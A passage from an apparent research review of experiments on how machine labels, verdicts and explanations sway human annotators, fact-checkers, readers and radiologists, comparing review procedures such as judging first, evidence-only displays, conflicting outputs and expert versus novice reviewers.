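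Evidence may do less harm because it leaves the conclusion to the reader. But the quotations may also have been sound even when the verdict was wrong, since a model can retrieve the right page and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. Jain and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which arises because they sorted sentences by whether the final verdict was right, not by whether the quotations were accurate and relevant. The 64 percent therefore doesn't show that people can resist misleading evidence, which would have to be tested with quotations chosen to mislead.

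Some of the "wrong" verdicts may also have been right. In *NewsBench* (2026), a test of AI news reporting, experts judging whether claims were true reached a chance-corrected agreement of only .39. A fact-checker then reviewed more than 200 claims that the experts had marked true and an AI judge had marked false. For 60 percent of these claims, either the AI judge was right or the claim was ambiguous. Jain and colleagues checked some of their own reference labels and found them very accurate. But if a reference label is wrong, a person whom the assistant correctly persuaded counts as overreliant.

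### Is a bare verdict harmless?

This experiment compared people who saw only a language model's verdict on factual claims with people who judged the claims unaided, a comparison missing from the research on hateful posts. When the model was wrong, people who saw only its verdict did worse than the unaided group, but not significantly. People who saw the verdict with the model's confidence did significantly worse than the unaided group (*p* = .042). These results don't establish that a verdict is safe by itself or that adding the confidence figure makes it harmful.

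The size of the effects doesn't support that conclusion. The paper reports them as changes in the log odds of a correct answer. The verdict with confidence changed the log odds by −0.356, which would lower accuracy from 61.5 percent to about 53 percent. Three other versions had no significant effect: the verdict alone, and the evidence and reasoning with and without confidence. Their changes ranged from −0.172 to −0.343, which would lower accuracy to between 57 and 53 percent, so the largest of them was almost the same as the significant one.

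A non-significant result means the data are compatible with no effect, but they may also be compatible with a large one. Suppose the verdict alone had the weakest of the three effects, and the team measured it about as precisely as the effect of the verdict with confidence. The 95 percent confidence interval would run from a loss of about 13 points to a gain of about four. To show that the verdict alone is safe, researchers would have to decide how much harm is acceptable and collect enough data to rule out anything worse.

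There is also reason to expect that the bare verdict did some harm when it was wrong. It significantly raised accuracy when it was right, so people were using it. To avoid following a wrong verdict, they would have had to recognize the error using only their own searches.

The result for evidence is also uncertain. By the same rough calculation, its effect when the assistant was wrong could range from a loss of about six points to a gain of about ten. This range includes a small loss but excludes one as large as the loss from evidence, reasoning and verdict together.

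### Bonuses and practice

Jain and colleagues tested whether people follow wrong labels only to save effort by offering some participants a bonus equal to their hourly rate if they judged at least 80 percent of the sentences correctly. On sentences the assistant got wrong, the bonus raised unaided participants' accuracy from 61.4 to 67.1 percent. But participants who saw the assistant's evidence, reasoning and verdict still did much worse on those sentences than unaided participants with the same bonus. Their accuracy was about 40 percent, based on the reported effect.

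A desire to save effort is therefore unlikely to fully account for the result. Anchoring would fit it, but so would the simpler possibility that people read the explanation carefully and believed it. The bonus may also have been too weak to make people work harder, since it did not significantly raise overall accuracy in any group.

In a later wave, the team drew on the same pool of crowdworkers, who by then had more practice. Their unaided accuracy on the 280 sentences had risen from 67.3 to 74.1 percent. Evidence no longer made a significant difference, perhaps because people had become better at finding it themselves. The full output with confidence significantly lowered accuracy, to 70.0 percent, but had no significant effect when the confidence was left out.

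Jain and colleagues attribute the change to practice, and conclude that the help people need depends on their current skill. But the mix of sentences had also changed. In the earlier wave, participants saw only sentences on which the assistant's confidence was 75 percent or lower. In the later wave, they saw sentences from the full set of 1,918, on which the assistant was right 88 percent of the time. Someone who has just seen a series of correct verdicts has good reason to trust the next one, even if the assistant's confidence in it is low. The experiment can't separate this effect from the effect of practice.

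### Doubtful sentences are not an ordinary queue

The team focused on the 280 sentences because it wanted to use the model's verdict whenever the model was confident and leave the rest to people. The model alone was right on 87.7 percent of all the sentences. When a majority of unaided people decided the 280 doubtful ones, overall accuracy rose to 89.3 percent, and when people had the evidence, it reached 91.3 percent.

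Some of that last gain may come from practice, because people from all the earlier experiments could join the group with evidence. In the later wave, combining the model with unaided people gave 90.3 percent, compared with 90.5 percent when evidence was added and 88.9 percent with the full output and confidence. The team chose the 62 percent threshold using the same sentences on which it measured the benefit, which probably makes the method look slightly better than it would on new sentences.

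The results for doubtful sentences may not apply to most annotation projects, which have people review everything or a sample of everything. The 280 doubtful sentences are 15 percent of the set. The model was right on about 92 percent of the other 1,638, so reviewers would have had much more to gain from its verdicts there and fewer chances to be misled.

This could change which kind of help is best. If the assistant were right 88 percent of the time and people used its help as they did on the 280 sentences, seeing the evidence, reasoning and verdict would raise accuracy by about 11 points, compared with about seven for seeing only the search results and evidence. The real gains would probably be smaller, since people need less help with easy sentences. But Jain and colleagues found that some other versions beat evidence alone where the model was more confident.

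Routing also leaves many of the model's mistakes unreviewed. The model misjudged about 236 of the 1,918 sentences, but only about 111 of those were among the doubtful 280. Better help with the doubtful sentences would not correct the other 125, because nobody would review them.

Another way to use a model's verdict is to count it as a vote without showing it to anyone. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) simulated this with data from ten experiments, including one on news headlines. A person and an AI system judged each case separately, and a second person decided when the two disagreed. This was 4.5 points more accurate than showing people the AI's advice, although it needed a second person in 22 to 49 percent of cases.

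When the AI was wrong, however, the method did about 12 points worse than showing the advice. The second person sided with the AI's wrong answer 53 percent of the time, without having seen it. The method still did better overall because the AI was right in 77 percent of cases. It might do worse on a queue of doubtful cases.

### Retrieved passages or a written explanation

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) compared the effects of showing people a model's explanations and showing them the Wikipedia passages on which the explanations were based. Eighty crowdworkers, 16 in each of five groups, judged 20 claims each. Other people had written the claims from Wikipedia to fool readers, and half were false. For each claim, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 was given ten paragraphs retrieved from Wikipedia and produced a verdict on whether they supported the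 claim, along with an explanation. Its verdicts were right 78 percent of the time.

People who saw the ten paragraphs judged 73 percent of claims correctly, and people who saw the explanation judged 74 percent correctly. They spent two and a half minutes per claim with the paragraphs and one minute with the explanation. The explanation was the better tool on average, but the result is different when the claims are separated by whether GPT-3.5 was right.

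| Shown with the claim | GPT-3.5 right | GPT-3.5 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% |
| Ten paragraphs | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation with verdict | 87% | 35% |
| Paragraphs and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Explanations for and against | 73% | 56% |

Undercorrection with the explanation was 65 percent, and overreliance was 14 points relative to the unaided group. But that group saw only the claim and could not search, so its members were mostly guessing. When the explanation was wrong, people who saw it did 19 points worse than people who had the paragraphs. This 19-point gap is a better guide to what a reviewer loses by reading the explanation instead of the source.

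People shown the explanation with the paragraphs could check one against the other. They spent time on both, 2.7 minutes per claim, and most said they had relied on the paragraphs. But when the explanation was wrong, they did worse than people who had only the paragraphs. The paper's introduction says the combination significantly reduced overreliance, but the improvement over the explanation alone, from 35 to 43 percent, was not statistically significant. With 16 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a useful effect.

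People often caught a wrong explanation because it contradicted itself. One claim, worded in a roundabout way, was that Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. GPT-3.5 labeled this false, then wrote that he had died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and was buried in the Bronx. Such contradictions accounted for about 41 percent of the cases in which people who saw only the explanation correctly overruled the model. A better model would make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones might be harder to catch if its explanations were more coherent.

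A larger, more recent experiment found a similar split between passages and explanations. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) gave 162 crowdworkers an AI system's answers to questions about three articles on endangered animals, such as where a study took place. The researchers made about 30 percent of the answers wrong. One group could consult the full article, another saw the three most relevant passages, and a third saw an explanation written by gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. The paper reports overall accuracy and how often people accepted the answers, and undercorrection and overcorrection can be calculated from these figures.

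| Shown with the answer | Undercorrection | Overcorrection | Seconds per correct judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 26% | 9% | 46 |
| Three passages | 19% | 16% | 33 |
| Explanation | 60% | 2% | 25 |

Overall accuracy was 86, 83 and 81 percent, and the differences were not significant. Someone who measured only accuracy and speed would probably choose the explanations, even though people accepted more than twice as many wrong answers with them. With the passages, people rejected more right answers, perhaps because three paragraphs did not always contain enough to confirm them.

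The explanations in this experiment were unusually one-sided. The team had instructed the model to justify every answer, although it sometimes explained why a wrong answer was wrong. Participants had no access to the article, and they had read that a different AI would check the answer and say whether it was correct. The 60 percent therefore describes people who relied on a model told to defend the answer, while believing it was an independent check. Every group saw the AI's answer, so the experiment compares kinds of help but can't show how much the answer itself influenced people.

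Participants did not trust the explanations more than other groups trusted the article or the passages, but they did trust the system that had produced the answers more. Irons and colleagues suggest that help finding information keeps people involved in the task, whereas help with the decision makes them less alert. People do use evidence when it is easy to open. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 participants about their decisions, and the participants named evidence more often than any other information on the screen.

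### Arguments for both sides

When people see opposing explanations, they can't simply accept the machine's conclusion. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, these explanations raised accuracy from 35 to 56 percent on claims that the ordinary explanation got wrong, but lowered it from 87 to 73 percent on claims that it got right. Overall, accuracy was no better than with the retrieved paragraphs.

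A language model can argue well for a falsehood. One claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third for career wins. When arguing against the claim, GPT-3.5 correctly stated that Torre ranked fifth, but when arguing for it, GPT-3.5 repeated that he ranked third and attributed this to Wikipedia. A reader without the source cannot tell which ranking is invented. Sometimes GPT-3.5 failed to argue for the wrong side and gave the same answer both times. This helped people, but it would be less likely with a model that follows instructions more reliably.

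Jain and colleagues had even less success with two opposing outputs. Accuracy on the doubtful sentences was 64.9 percent, the lowest of the ten groups, though not significantly below unaided accuracy. People had about twice as much to read as in the next longest version and may have stopped paying attention. The team also had not trained its model to argue for both sides. In the experiment by Sekwenz and colleagues, arguments for and against helped people who reported illegal posts, but only when a single suggestion would have been wrong. Showing both sides weakened the influence of wrong verdicts in all three studies, but in the two on factual claims, people also lost the benefit of right ones.

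### What readers believe after a fact-check

Participants in these experiments had to decide whether a statement was accurate, which is roughly what a fact-checker does. Other experiments measure whether readers believe a headline or would share it. Unlike fact-checkers, readers have no duty to investigate, and they may keep an opinion for reasons unrelated to the evidence. The professional fact-checkers interviewed for *Show Me the Work* (2025) described evidence as the foundation of a verdict, though some found it hard to say exactly how they reached one, and one spoke of instinct. Most were not solely responsible for the final decision. Results about readers can show how persuasive a wrong verdict is, but not how often a newsroom would publish one.

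The best-known study of readers is *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, by DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024). The team showed 2,159 American adults 40 political headlines, half of them true. Some participants said whether they believed each headline, and others said whether they would share it. One group saw only the headlines, a second always saw a fact-check by the early-2023 version of ChatGPT, and a third could click to see it. A fourth group saw fact-checks written by people.

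ChatGPT had no access to the web and was poor at fact-checking recent news. It called 18 of the 20 false headlines false and was unsure about the other two. But it confirmed only three of the 20 true headlines, called four false and was unsure about 13. The researchers measured discernment, the share of true headlines people believed minus the share of false ones they believed. ChatGPT's fact-checks lowered discernment by 4.5 points, which was not statistically significant, while human fact-checks raised it by 18 points.

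This gap does not show that people trust human fact-checkers more. The human fact-checks always gave the right verdict, opened by clearly stating whether the claim was true or false, and commented on the publisher's reputation. ChatGPT's fact-checks gave the right verdict on 21 of the 40 headlines and were often vague. The team also collected the data on human fact-checks a year later, so participants were not randomly assigned to human or ChatGPT fact-checks.

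The team then compared people who always saw ChatGPT's verdicts with people who saw none. Among those who saw verdicts, belief was 12.8 points lower for the four true headlines that ChatGPT called false and 9.1 points higher for the two false headlines it was unsure about. Correct verdicts sometimes helped, as people were 11.1 points more willing to share the three true headlines that ChatGPT confirmed. This analysis was exploratory, meaning that the team had not predicted the results, and each figure depends on so few headlines that something particular to one of them could account for much of the effect.

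Readers who chose to see ChatGPT's fact-checks were more likely to believe false headlines than those who did not, even when ChatGPT had correctly called them false. DeVerna and colleagues point out that people may have chosen to check headlines they already believed, to confirm their opinion or to see whether the AI would get it wrong, so this result doesn't show that the fact-checks backfired.

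A newer model makes fewer mistakes, but its mistakes still influence people. He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, used chatbots based on OpenAI's GPT-5.1. Each chatbot searched the web, drawing mainly on either left-leaning or right-leaning news outlets, and the chatbots gave the right verdict on 80 to 91 percent of headlines. Across two experiments, 705 people each rated their trust in eight headlines from 1 to 5, discussed each headline with a chatbot and rated their trust again. The table gives the average change in rating for each experiment.

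| Chatbot's verdict | True headlines | False headlines |
|---|---|---|
| "True" | +0.93 and +1.09 | +0.45 and +0.27 |
| "False" | −0.96 and −1.02 | −0.78 and −0.85 |
| "Unverifiable" | −0.63 and +0.19 | −0.49 and −0.66 |

A verdict of "true" raised trust in true headlines two to four times as much as in false ones, so readers did not just accept whatever the chatbot told them. But a verdict of "false" lowered trust in true headlines at least as much as in false ones. Readers trusted true headlines more to begin with, so their trust had more room to fall. The experiments had no control group that rated the headlines twice without a chatbot, but rereading alone is unlikely to explain why trust rose after a "true" verdict and fell after a "false" one. The chatbot always gave reasons and sources with its verdict, so the experiments can't show which of these persuaded people.

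Political distance between the reader and the chatbot made little difference. In the first experiment, He and colleagues found that trust in true headlines the chatbot confirmed rose less when both the chatbot and the headline were politically distant from the reader. They found no such pattern for false headlines.

The two studies found opposite effects of uncertain verdicts. Uncertain verdicts from ChatGPT made people more likely to believe false headlines in 2023, whereas "unverifiable" verdicts lowered trust in them in the later experiments. The earlier result depends on only two headlines, so it may be due to chance. The wording could also explain the difference, because the 2023 answers often began with a phrase like "It is possible that", which readers can easily take as mild support for the claim.

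## Experiments that change the order or the work of reviewing

The simplest way to limit a label's influence is to record the reviewer's judgment before showing the label, then let the reviewer change the answer. Other remedies show the label from the start but change the reviewer's task, for example by making reviewers type in the right value whenever they reject a label, or by showing them two machine outputs that disagree.

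### Deciding first about pictures of meals

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, showed 199 crowdworkers photographs of meals. For each meal, participants had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and replace it with a low-carbohydrate one with a similar flavor. A simulated AI suggested replacements. For a quarter of the meals, it failed to recognize the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and suggested replacing a different one.

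Some participants worked without suggestions, and others saw the suggestions at once, with an explanation. Each of three other designs added one requirement: participants had to make their own decision first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it. The researchers call these requirements cognitive forcing functions because they are meant to interrupt quick, habitual decisions. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient to remove.

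| | Meals the system got wrong | All meals |
|---|---|---|
| No suggestion | 49% | 42% |
| Suggestion at once | 8% | 56% |
| Suggestion after an obstacle | 27% | 57% |

The obstacles cut overreliance roughly in half, from 41 points to 22, and undercorrection fell from 64 to 48 percent. But accuracy across all the meals hardly changed. The figures imply that people with an obstacle were right on about 67 percent of the meals the system got right, compared with 72 percent for people who saw the suggestion at once.

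These results pool the three obstacles, and Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences among them. Deciding first may therefore work no better than a pause that gives people time to look at the meal. The obstacles also made the system seem more complex. They significantly improved the choice of both the ingredient and its replacement only among participants who enjoy effortful thinking.

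What people see after their first decision also matters. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024), some participants decided first and then read why the AI's choice was better than their own. They followed wrong suggestions about as often as people who saw an ordinary explanation of the AI's choice. According to the paper, this may be because an argument against a person's own choice is more persuasive, which may cancel the benefit of deciding first.

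### Radiologists who saw the machine's findings before or after

In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) varied when 19 veterinary radiologists at the pet healthcare company Mars saw an AI tool's output. The radiologists examined 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. The tool gave a confidence score for each finding and flagged those at 60 percent or more with a red triangle. Eleven radiologists saw this output with the X-ray. The other eight saw it only after entering a provisional diagnosis, which they could then change.

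| | Output shown from the start | Output shown after a diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged findings the radiologist also reported | 71% | 65% |
| The same, non-critical findings only | 76% | 65% |
| The same, critical findings only | 67% | 65% |
| Accuracy on all findings | 91% | 90% |
| Accuracy on clearer findings, tool right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy on clearer findings, tool wrong | 62% | 66% |
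| Images on which the tool seemed useful | 36% | 17% |

"Clearer findings" are those on which the team expected radiologists to disagree least. Both the differences and the experiment were small, and the six-point gap in the first row was significant only by a lenient standard (one-sided *p* = .07).

Comparing findings just below and just above the 60 percent threshold gives better evidence that the flags themselves influenced people. Radiologists who saw the output from the start reported 20 percent of findings just below the threshold and 48 percent of those just above it, a rise of 28 points. Those who diagnosed first reported 25 and 40 percent, a rise of 15 points. They had mostly made up their minds without the flags, so their rise probably reflects what was visible in the X-rays. The difference between the two groups suggests that the flags added about 13 points for radiologists who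 saw the output from the start.

The tool had less influence on radiologists who diagnosed first, mainly because they then largely ignored it. They changed only 70 of their 10,560 judgments, or 5 percent of those that conflicted with the tool. The tool alone was right on 94 percent of findings, more than either group of radiologists, so they could have benefited from it. Radiologists who saw its output from the start were also more likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it.

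Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image. But individual averages ranged from about one minute to more than six, so the study could have missed a difference of a minute or so between the groups.

In the invented example of 1,000 posts, reviewers who judged first would disagree with the machine on 220. If they kept their own judgment on all but a random 5 percent of those, they would end up with about 148 errors, compared with 90 when they saw the labels first. But the errors they shared with the machine would fall from 45 to about 19. Judging first would suit a project where copied mistakes are a bigger concern than scattered ones, especially if a second person reviewed the disagreements.

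### No direct test on text labels

Neither experiment involved classifying text. Reviewers of text might revise their judgments more readily than radiologists, because they can reread a short post in seconds, or less readily if they think the label is a matter of opinion. Fogliato and colleagues also cite two earlier experiments with lay participants that tested the same change of order. One found a marginal gain in accuracy from judging first, and the other found no difference.

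None of the text studies described so far randomly assigned people to see the same label before or after judging. In the news study by Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues, for example, everyone judged first. *When Models Disagree* (2026) describes a similar two-round procedure for labeling 40 public comments, including some about the US food assistance program SNAP. Four language models and one person labeled the comments independently, then revised their labels after seeing everyone else's. The person noted that a model's label, "unworkable requirements", had helped guide one revision. With only one person and no label-first condition, the study can't show whether labeling independently first reduced the models' influence. A direct test would need three groups working on the same texts: one unaided, one that saw the label before judging and one that saw it after.

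### A duty to supply the right value

In the largest experiment on the work of reviewing, Beck and colleagues tested their predictions about effort, first impressions and trust. They had 2,784 US crowdworkers check greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. A worker might read that a company's "2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", and have to judge whether this was correct. Scope 3 means indirect emissions, such as those from business travel. The team wrote the figures by hand, without AI, and planted errors like those that language models had made in earlier work.

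The team randomly varied three things. Half the participants had to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected the AI's, while the rest only had to mark it as incorrect. The first three figures were correct for half the participants and wrong for the rest. Half could win a £0.75 bonus, on top of £1.95 for the task, if they were among the most accurate tenth. The results come from the next seven tables, four with a wrong figure and three with a correct one.

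Participants who had to supply the correct figure rejected fewer figures, whether right or wrong. Undercorrection rose and overcorrection fell, as the effort explanation predicts. In their abstract, Beck and colleagues emphasize the rise in undercorrection, writing that the duty to correct "reduced human engagement" and made people accept more wrong suggestions. Yet these participants were slightly more accurate, at 68 percent compared with 66 percent (*p* = .028). Since four figures were wrong and three were right, overcorrection must have fallen by at least about five points, and by more than undercorrection rose. A regression that adjusted for demographics, attitudes to AI and time spent also found fewer corrections and overcorrections but no change in accuracy, so it is unclear whether the duty to correct made people better or worse at the task.

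Whether a project should want this depends on how often its machine is right and on the purpose of the review. If nine labels in ten are right, avoiding needless rejections matters more than it did in this experiment. If the purpose is to find the machine's mistakes, a rise in undercorrection works against that purpose. Beck and colleagues suggest splitting the work, so that one group judges whether each label is right and another corrects the labels the first group rejects. Their accuracy score counted only whether people accepted or rejected each figure, not whether the replacements they typed were right.

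Neither the early errors nor the bonus made a meaningful difference. The prediction about first impressions may still hold in longer sessions. Anyone who didn't notice the early errors had no reason to become more careful, and the bonus may have been too small or too hard to win.

The kind of error made a much larger difference than any of the three changes to the task.

| Planted error | Share caught |
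|---|---|
| Misspelled figure, for example with two digits confused | 82% |
| Figure from the wrong cell (another year or scope) | About 77% |
| Figure that broke the definitions in the instructions | 31% |

People could catch the first two kinds by comparing the figure with the table. To catch the third, they had to apply rules, such as the rule that the figure must cover the whole company. The same difficulty led people to reject correct figures. Only 21 percent accepted a correct figure for BlackBerry, because recognizing it as correct took specialist knowledge. This figure seems to have been one of only three correct ones in the scored set, so it probably accounts for much of the overcorrection. Each kind of error also appeared in very few tables, so the percentages generalize less than the number of participants suggests.

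The experiment had no unaided control, so it can't show how many of these mistakes the AI's figures caused. Someone who misunderstood the definitions might have picked the same wrong figure from the table without any suggestion.

The same gap limits the finding about attitudes. Among participants who had answered six questions about AI and automation at least a week earlier, those with less favorable views caught more errors, rejected more correct figures and were more accurate overall. Beck and colleagues call attitudes the strongest predictor of performance and attribute "dangerous overreliance" to people who favor automation. However, more than half of the scored figures were wrong, which gave an advantage to anyone inclined to reject them. If the machine were usually right, the sceptics' needless rejections could cancel that advantage. Researchers also cannot assign attitudes at random,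 so some other difference between sceptics and enthusiasts may explain the result.

### Fewer people say "I don't know"

Annotation forms often include an option such as "unclear", which helps a project find texts that need a second look. Seeing a machine's answer may discourage people from choosing that option. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments that asked 3,132 people six hard questions about visual details in films, such as the color of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and always let them decline to answer. The team chose questions that its model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong.

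In the first four experiments, participants could choose whether to ask the AI. In the first experiment, they declined to answer 36 percent of questions when they had no AI and 6 percent when they could consult it. The fifth experiment, with 853 people, is closest to label-first presentation because the AI's answer appeared automatically. Some participants also earned ten cents for each right answer and lost ten cents for each wrong one, with no gain or loss for declining. Each share of wrong answers in the table is 100 percent minus the other two columns.

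| | Declined to answer | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 35% | 27% | 38% |
| Advice shown | 1% | 7% | 92% |
| No advice, money at stake | 39% | 27% | 34% |
| Advice shown, money at stake | 7% | 14% | 79% |

With the advice, the share of right answers fell from 27 to 7 percent, so some people must have given up answers they would otherwise have got right. Having money at stake helped a little, but at these rates the average participant with advice lost about 39 cents over the six questions, compared with about four cents for those without it. In an earlier experiment without money at stake, access to the AI raised people's average confidence in their answers from 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale.

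It was reasonable for participants to expect an AI system to know about films, and they didn't know that Marcoccia and colleagues had picked questions the model would get wrong. This weakens the team's argument that, because the advice was usually wrong, participants can't have been sensibly relying on a good tool. Newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, often answered the same questions correctly, though all the newer models tested failed on the hardest one.

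The effect may also be smaller for reviewers of text, who can check the label against the text in front of them, than for people recalling a film, who have only their memory unless they look the answer up. In these experiments, people always saw the advice before answering, so the results don't show whether answering first would preserve their doubts. A project that wants to know which texts are unclear could at least record reviewers' "unclear" answers before showing them the label.

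### Procedures in 2026 annotation projects

Three projects published in 2026 tried to limit the influence of machine output by changing how people review it. None compared its procedure with ordinary label-first review, and none measured how much time the change added.

The first is *WhoSaidIt*, from the language-learning company Duolingo. Its annotators made their judgments before they saw the model's output. A senior expert then checked selected cases where the annotator and the model disagreed, along with a random sample of labels. If a case remained ambiguous, the annotator's label stood. This procedure preserves an independent human judgment, but if the annotator and the model make the same mistake, the expert can catch it only in the random sample.

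Asking annotators for a judgment before showing them the machine's label probably gives up much of the time that pre-annotation saves. The two annotators in *Divide, Cache, Conquer* took about 50 percent longer when they worked without labels, and a judge-first procedure also requires a second look once the label appears. The X-ray experiment found no such delay, but its radiologists barely used the tool after making their own diagnoses.

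In *Double Triangle Annotation*, Yi (2026) showed reviewers two conflicting outputs instead of one. The task was to turn scanned pages of French medical directories from 1887 to 1906 into structured records of doctors' names, addresses and consulting hours. Two models from different companies read each page. The system automatically accepted any field on which the models agreed. Otherwise, a person saw both versions beside the scan, with the differing characters highlighted. A second pair of models and a second person repeated the process, and a final reviewer settled any remaining differences.

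In the finished set of 13,595 fields, the first two reviewers each had to look at only 12 to 14 percent, which must save a lot of work. On a test page with 380 fields, the final version had a word error rate of 0.3 percent. A random check of 60 automatically accepted fields found no mistakes, though with a sample of that size the true error rate could still be as high as about 5 percent. The finished set also left out the columns on which the models had agreed least.

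Yi argues that two conflicting outputs reduce anchoring because the reviewer can't simply accept one suggestion. An error that survived review shows a limit to this. The test page had the name "Taibout", split by a hyphen at the end of a line. Both models in the first pair read it as "Taitbout", so no one checked it. In the second pair, one model read "Taitbout" and the other "Taihout", and the reviewer chose "Taitbout". When both outputs are wrong, a reviewer may pick the more plausible one without looking for a third possibility. *Contrastive Explanations* similarly explains that a second option did not reduce overreliance in its experiment because the alternative was even worse whenever the AI's choice was wrong.

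Experiments give only modest support for showing two answers. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, showed people the two most likely answers from OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, each with a short explanation. The model had low confidence on the questions, which covered general knowledge, long documents and signs of deception, among other things. Accuracy rose from 28.4 percent unaided to 38.3 percent, about the same as the model's 37.7 percent. People improved by 17.4 points on questions the model got right and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points on those it got wrong. No group saw only the most likely answer, so the experiment can't show what the second one added.

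*Designing Effective AI Explanations for Misinformation Detection* (2025) reports similarly disappointing results for two kinds of explanation, one based on a post's content and one on social information. When the two conflicted, people were not significantly more accurate than with no explanation, although they found the pair more useful than either explanation alone. Jain and colleagues had more success when they showed people evidence without a verdict.

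Xu and colleagues also tried breaking each question into smaller ones. GPT-5-mini answered these, people checked only the answers in which its confidence was below 80 percent, and the model then combined everything into a final answer. This raised accuracy by 25 points on questions about long documents but did not improve it on detecting deception, perhaps because the smaller questions were about the topic of a conversation and not about whether the AI in it was being deceptive. Each result is based on only about 30 questions.

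An easier change is to make the reviewer choose a label instead of approving one. *Project KALEIDOSCOPE* (Tan, Jaggi and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool from GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, for checking chatbots' answers. Reviewers see a language model's suggested label and highlighted passages, but they have to select a label from the full list of options. Accepting the suggestion therefore takes as much work as rejecting it, whereas Beck and colleagues made rejecting more work by requiring a replacement figure.

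Tan and colleagues tried the tool with eight people for three weeks. Five of the six who answered a questionnaire said it made their evaluations more efficient, but they were rating the whole tool, including its automatic generation of test questions. The extra click probably takes little time, but it may not achieve much, since reviewers can still copy the suggestion they see. The MIT students who corrected parse trees also had to do a little work to approve each line, yet they left many of the parsers' apparent mistakes in place.

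## Comparisons between more and less expert reviewers

Studies use the word "expert" for people with quite different advantages. A reviewer checking the label "hateful" on the post "Send them all back where they came from" may have knowledge of the subject, such as familiarity with the club's supporters and their chants. They may have training in the labeling rules, having studied the platform's definition of hate speech and had a trainer correct their mistakes. They may have practice from judging thousands of posts. Or they may be familiar with AI and know what kinds of post a classifier tends to get wrong.

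Subject knowledge and training help reviewers reach an answer without the label, and practice helps them do so faster. Familiarity with AI only helps them judge when working without the label is worth the effort. The same person often has all four, so few experiments can separate their effects.

### Linguists with and without training in the rules

Dandapat, Biswas and colleagues (2009), in *Complex Linguistic Annotation*, came close to isolating the effect of training. Four people with postgraduate degrees in linguistics tagged Bangla words with their part of speech and details such as number. Two received in-house training, with three or four trial rounds and feedback on their mistakes. They then worked under the supervision of the people who had designed the tags. The other two received only written instructions.

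Each person tagged some text from scratch and also corrected a program's tags on the same text. The table shows how often each person's two versions agreed.

| | Tagger 65% accurate | Tagger 77% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Trained annotator 1 | 85.4% | 86.4% |
| Trained annotator 2 | 85.1% | 85.4% |
| Untrained annotator 1 | 68.2% | 59.1% |
| Untrained annotator 2 | 76.1% | 73.4% |

Dandapat and colleagues conclude that the machine's tags strongly influenced the untrained annotators and slightly influenced the trained ones. However, nobody tagged the same text from scratch twice, so some of the low agreement may be ordinary inconsistency. The untrained annotators made errors with no clear pattern and did not stick to the written rules. One rule was to tag a borrowed word by its role in the sentence if it appeared in Bangla script, and as a foreign word only if in a foreign script.

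The difference between the two taggers is better evidence of influence, because inconsistency alone should not depend on the tagger. Both untrained annotators departed further from their own earlier tags when they corrected the more accurate tagger's output, and the same happened with a simpler set of tags. According to the paper, this is because a good tagger's remaining mistakes fall on ambiguous words, which untrained people find hard to check. But the better tagger may also have corrected more of the mistakes these annotators had made when tagging from scratch. Without a gold standard, the experiment can show that the tags influenced untrained people more, but not that the tags did more harm to their accuracy.

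### Journalists and crowdworkers

Journalists have subject knowledge and practice in judging news. In *The Role of Explainability in Collaborative Human-AI Disinformation Detection*, Schmitt, Villa-Arenas and colleagues (2024) had 27 journalists and 406 crowdworkers rate the truthfulness of eight news items about the environment, crime and gender. Participants rated each item unaided, then rated it again after seeing a rating that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had prepared these ratings themselves and made two of the eight wrong, labeling one true story fake and one fake story true.

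| | Alone | After seeing the AI rating |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 73% | 82% |
| Journalists | 88% | 89% |

The ratings alone were 75 percent accurate. Crowdworkers improved significantly, but journalists did not. Journalists moved less than crowdworkers toward the two wrong ratings, though both groups became less accurate on those items. Schmitt and colleagues had chosen a clearly true story and a clearly fake one for the wrong ratings, to make the mistakes easier to notice. Journalists became slightly more accurate on the correctly rated items, which nearly offset their small losses on the other two, so their average hardly changed.

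Some participants also saw a short written explanation of the rating. With these explanations, crowdworkers were almost as accurate as journalists. However, people wrote the explanations to represent what an ideal future system might produce, and only ten journalists saw them. Two wrong ratings are also too few to show how journalists respond to machine errors in general.

It is not clear what protected the journalists. The paper credits them with higher media literacy, but they rated their own skills at 5.67 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.73 for the crowdworkers. The questionnaire asked people whether they thought they could, for example, identify misinformation, so it measured their confidence in their skills, which probably doesn't explain why the journalists did better at the task.

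### A little knowledge of AI

The largest experiment on familiarity with AI used aircraft identification, not text. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. They then usually saw a suggestion, randomly right or wrong, from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

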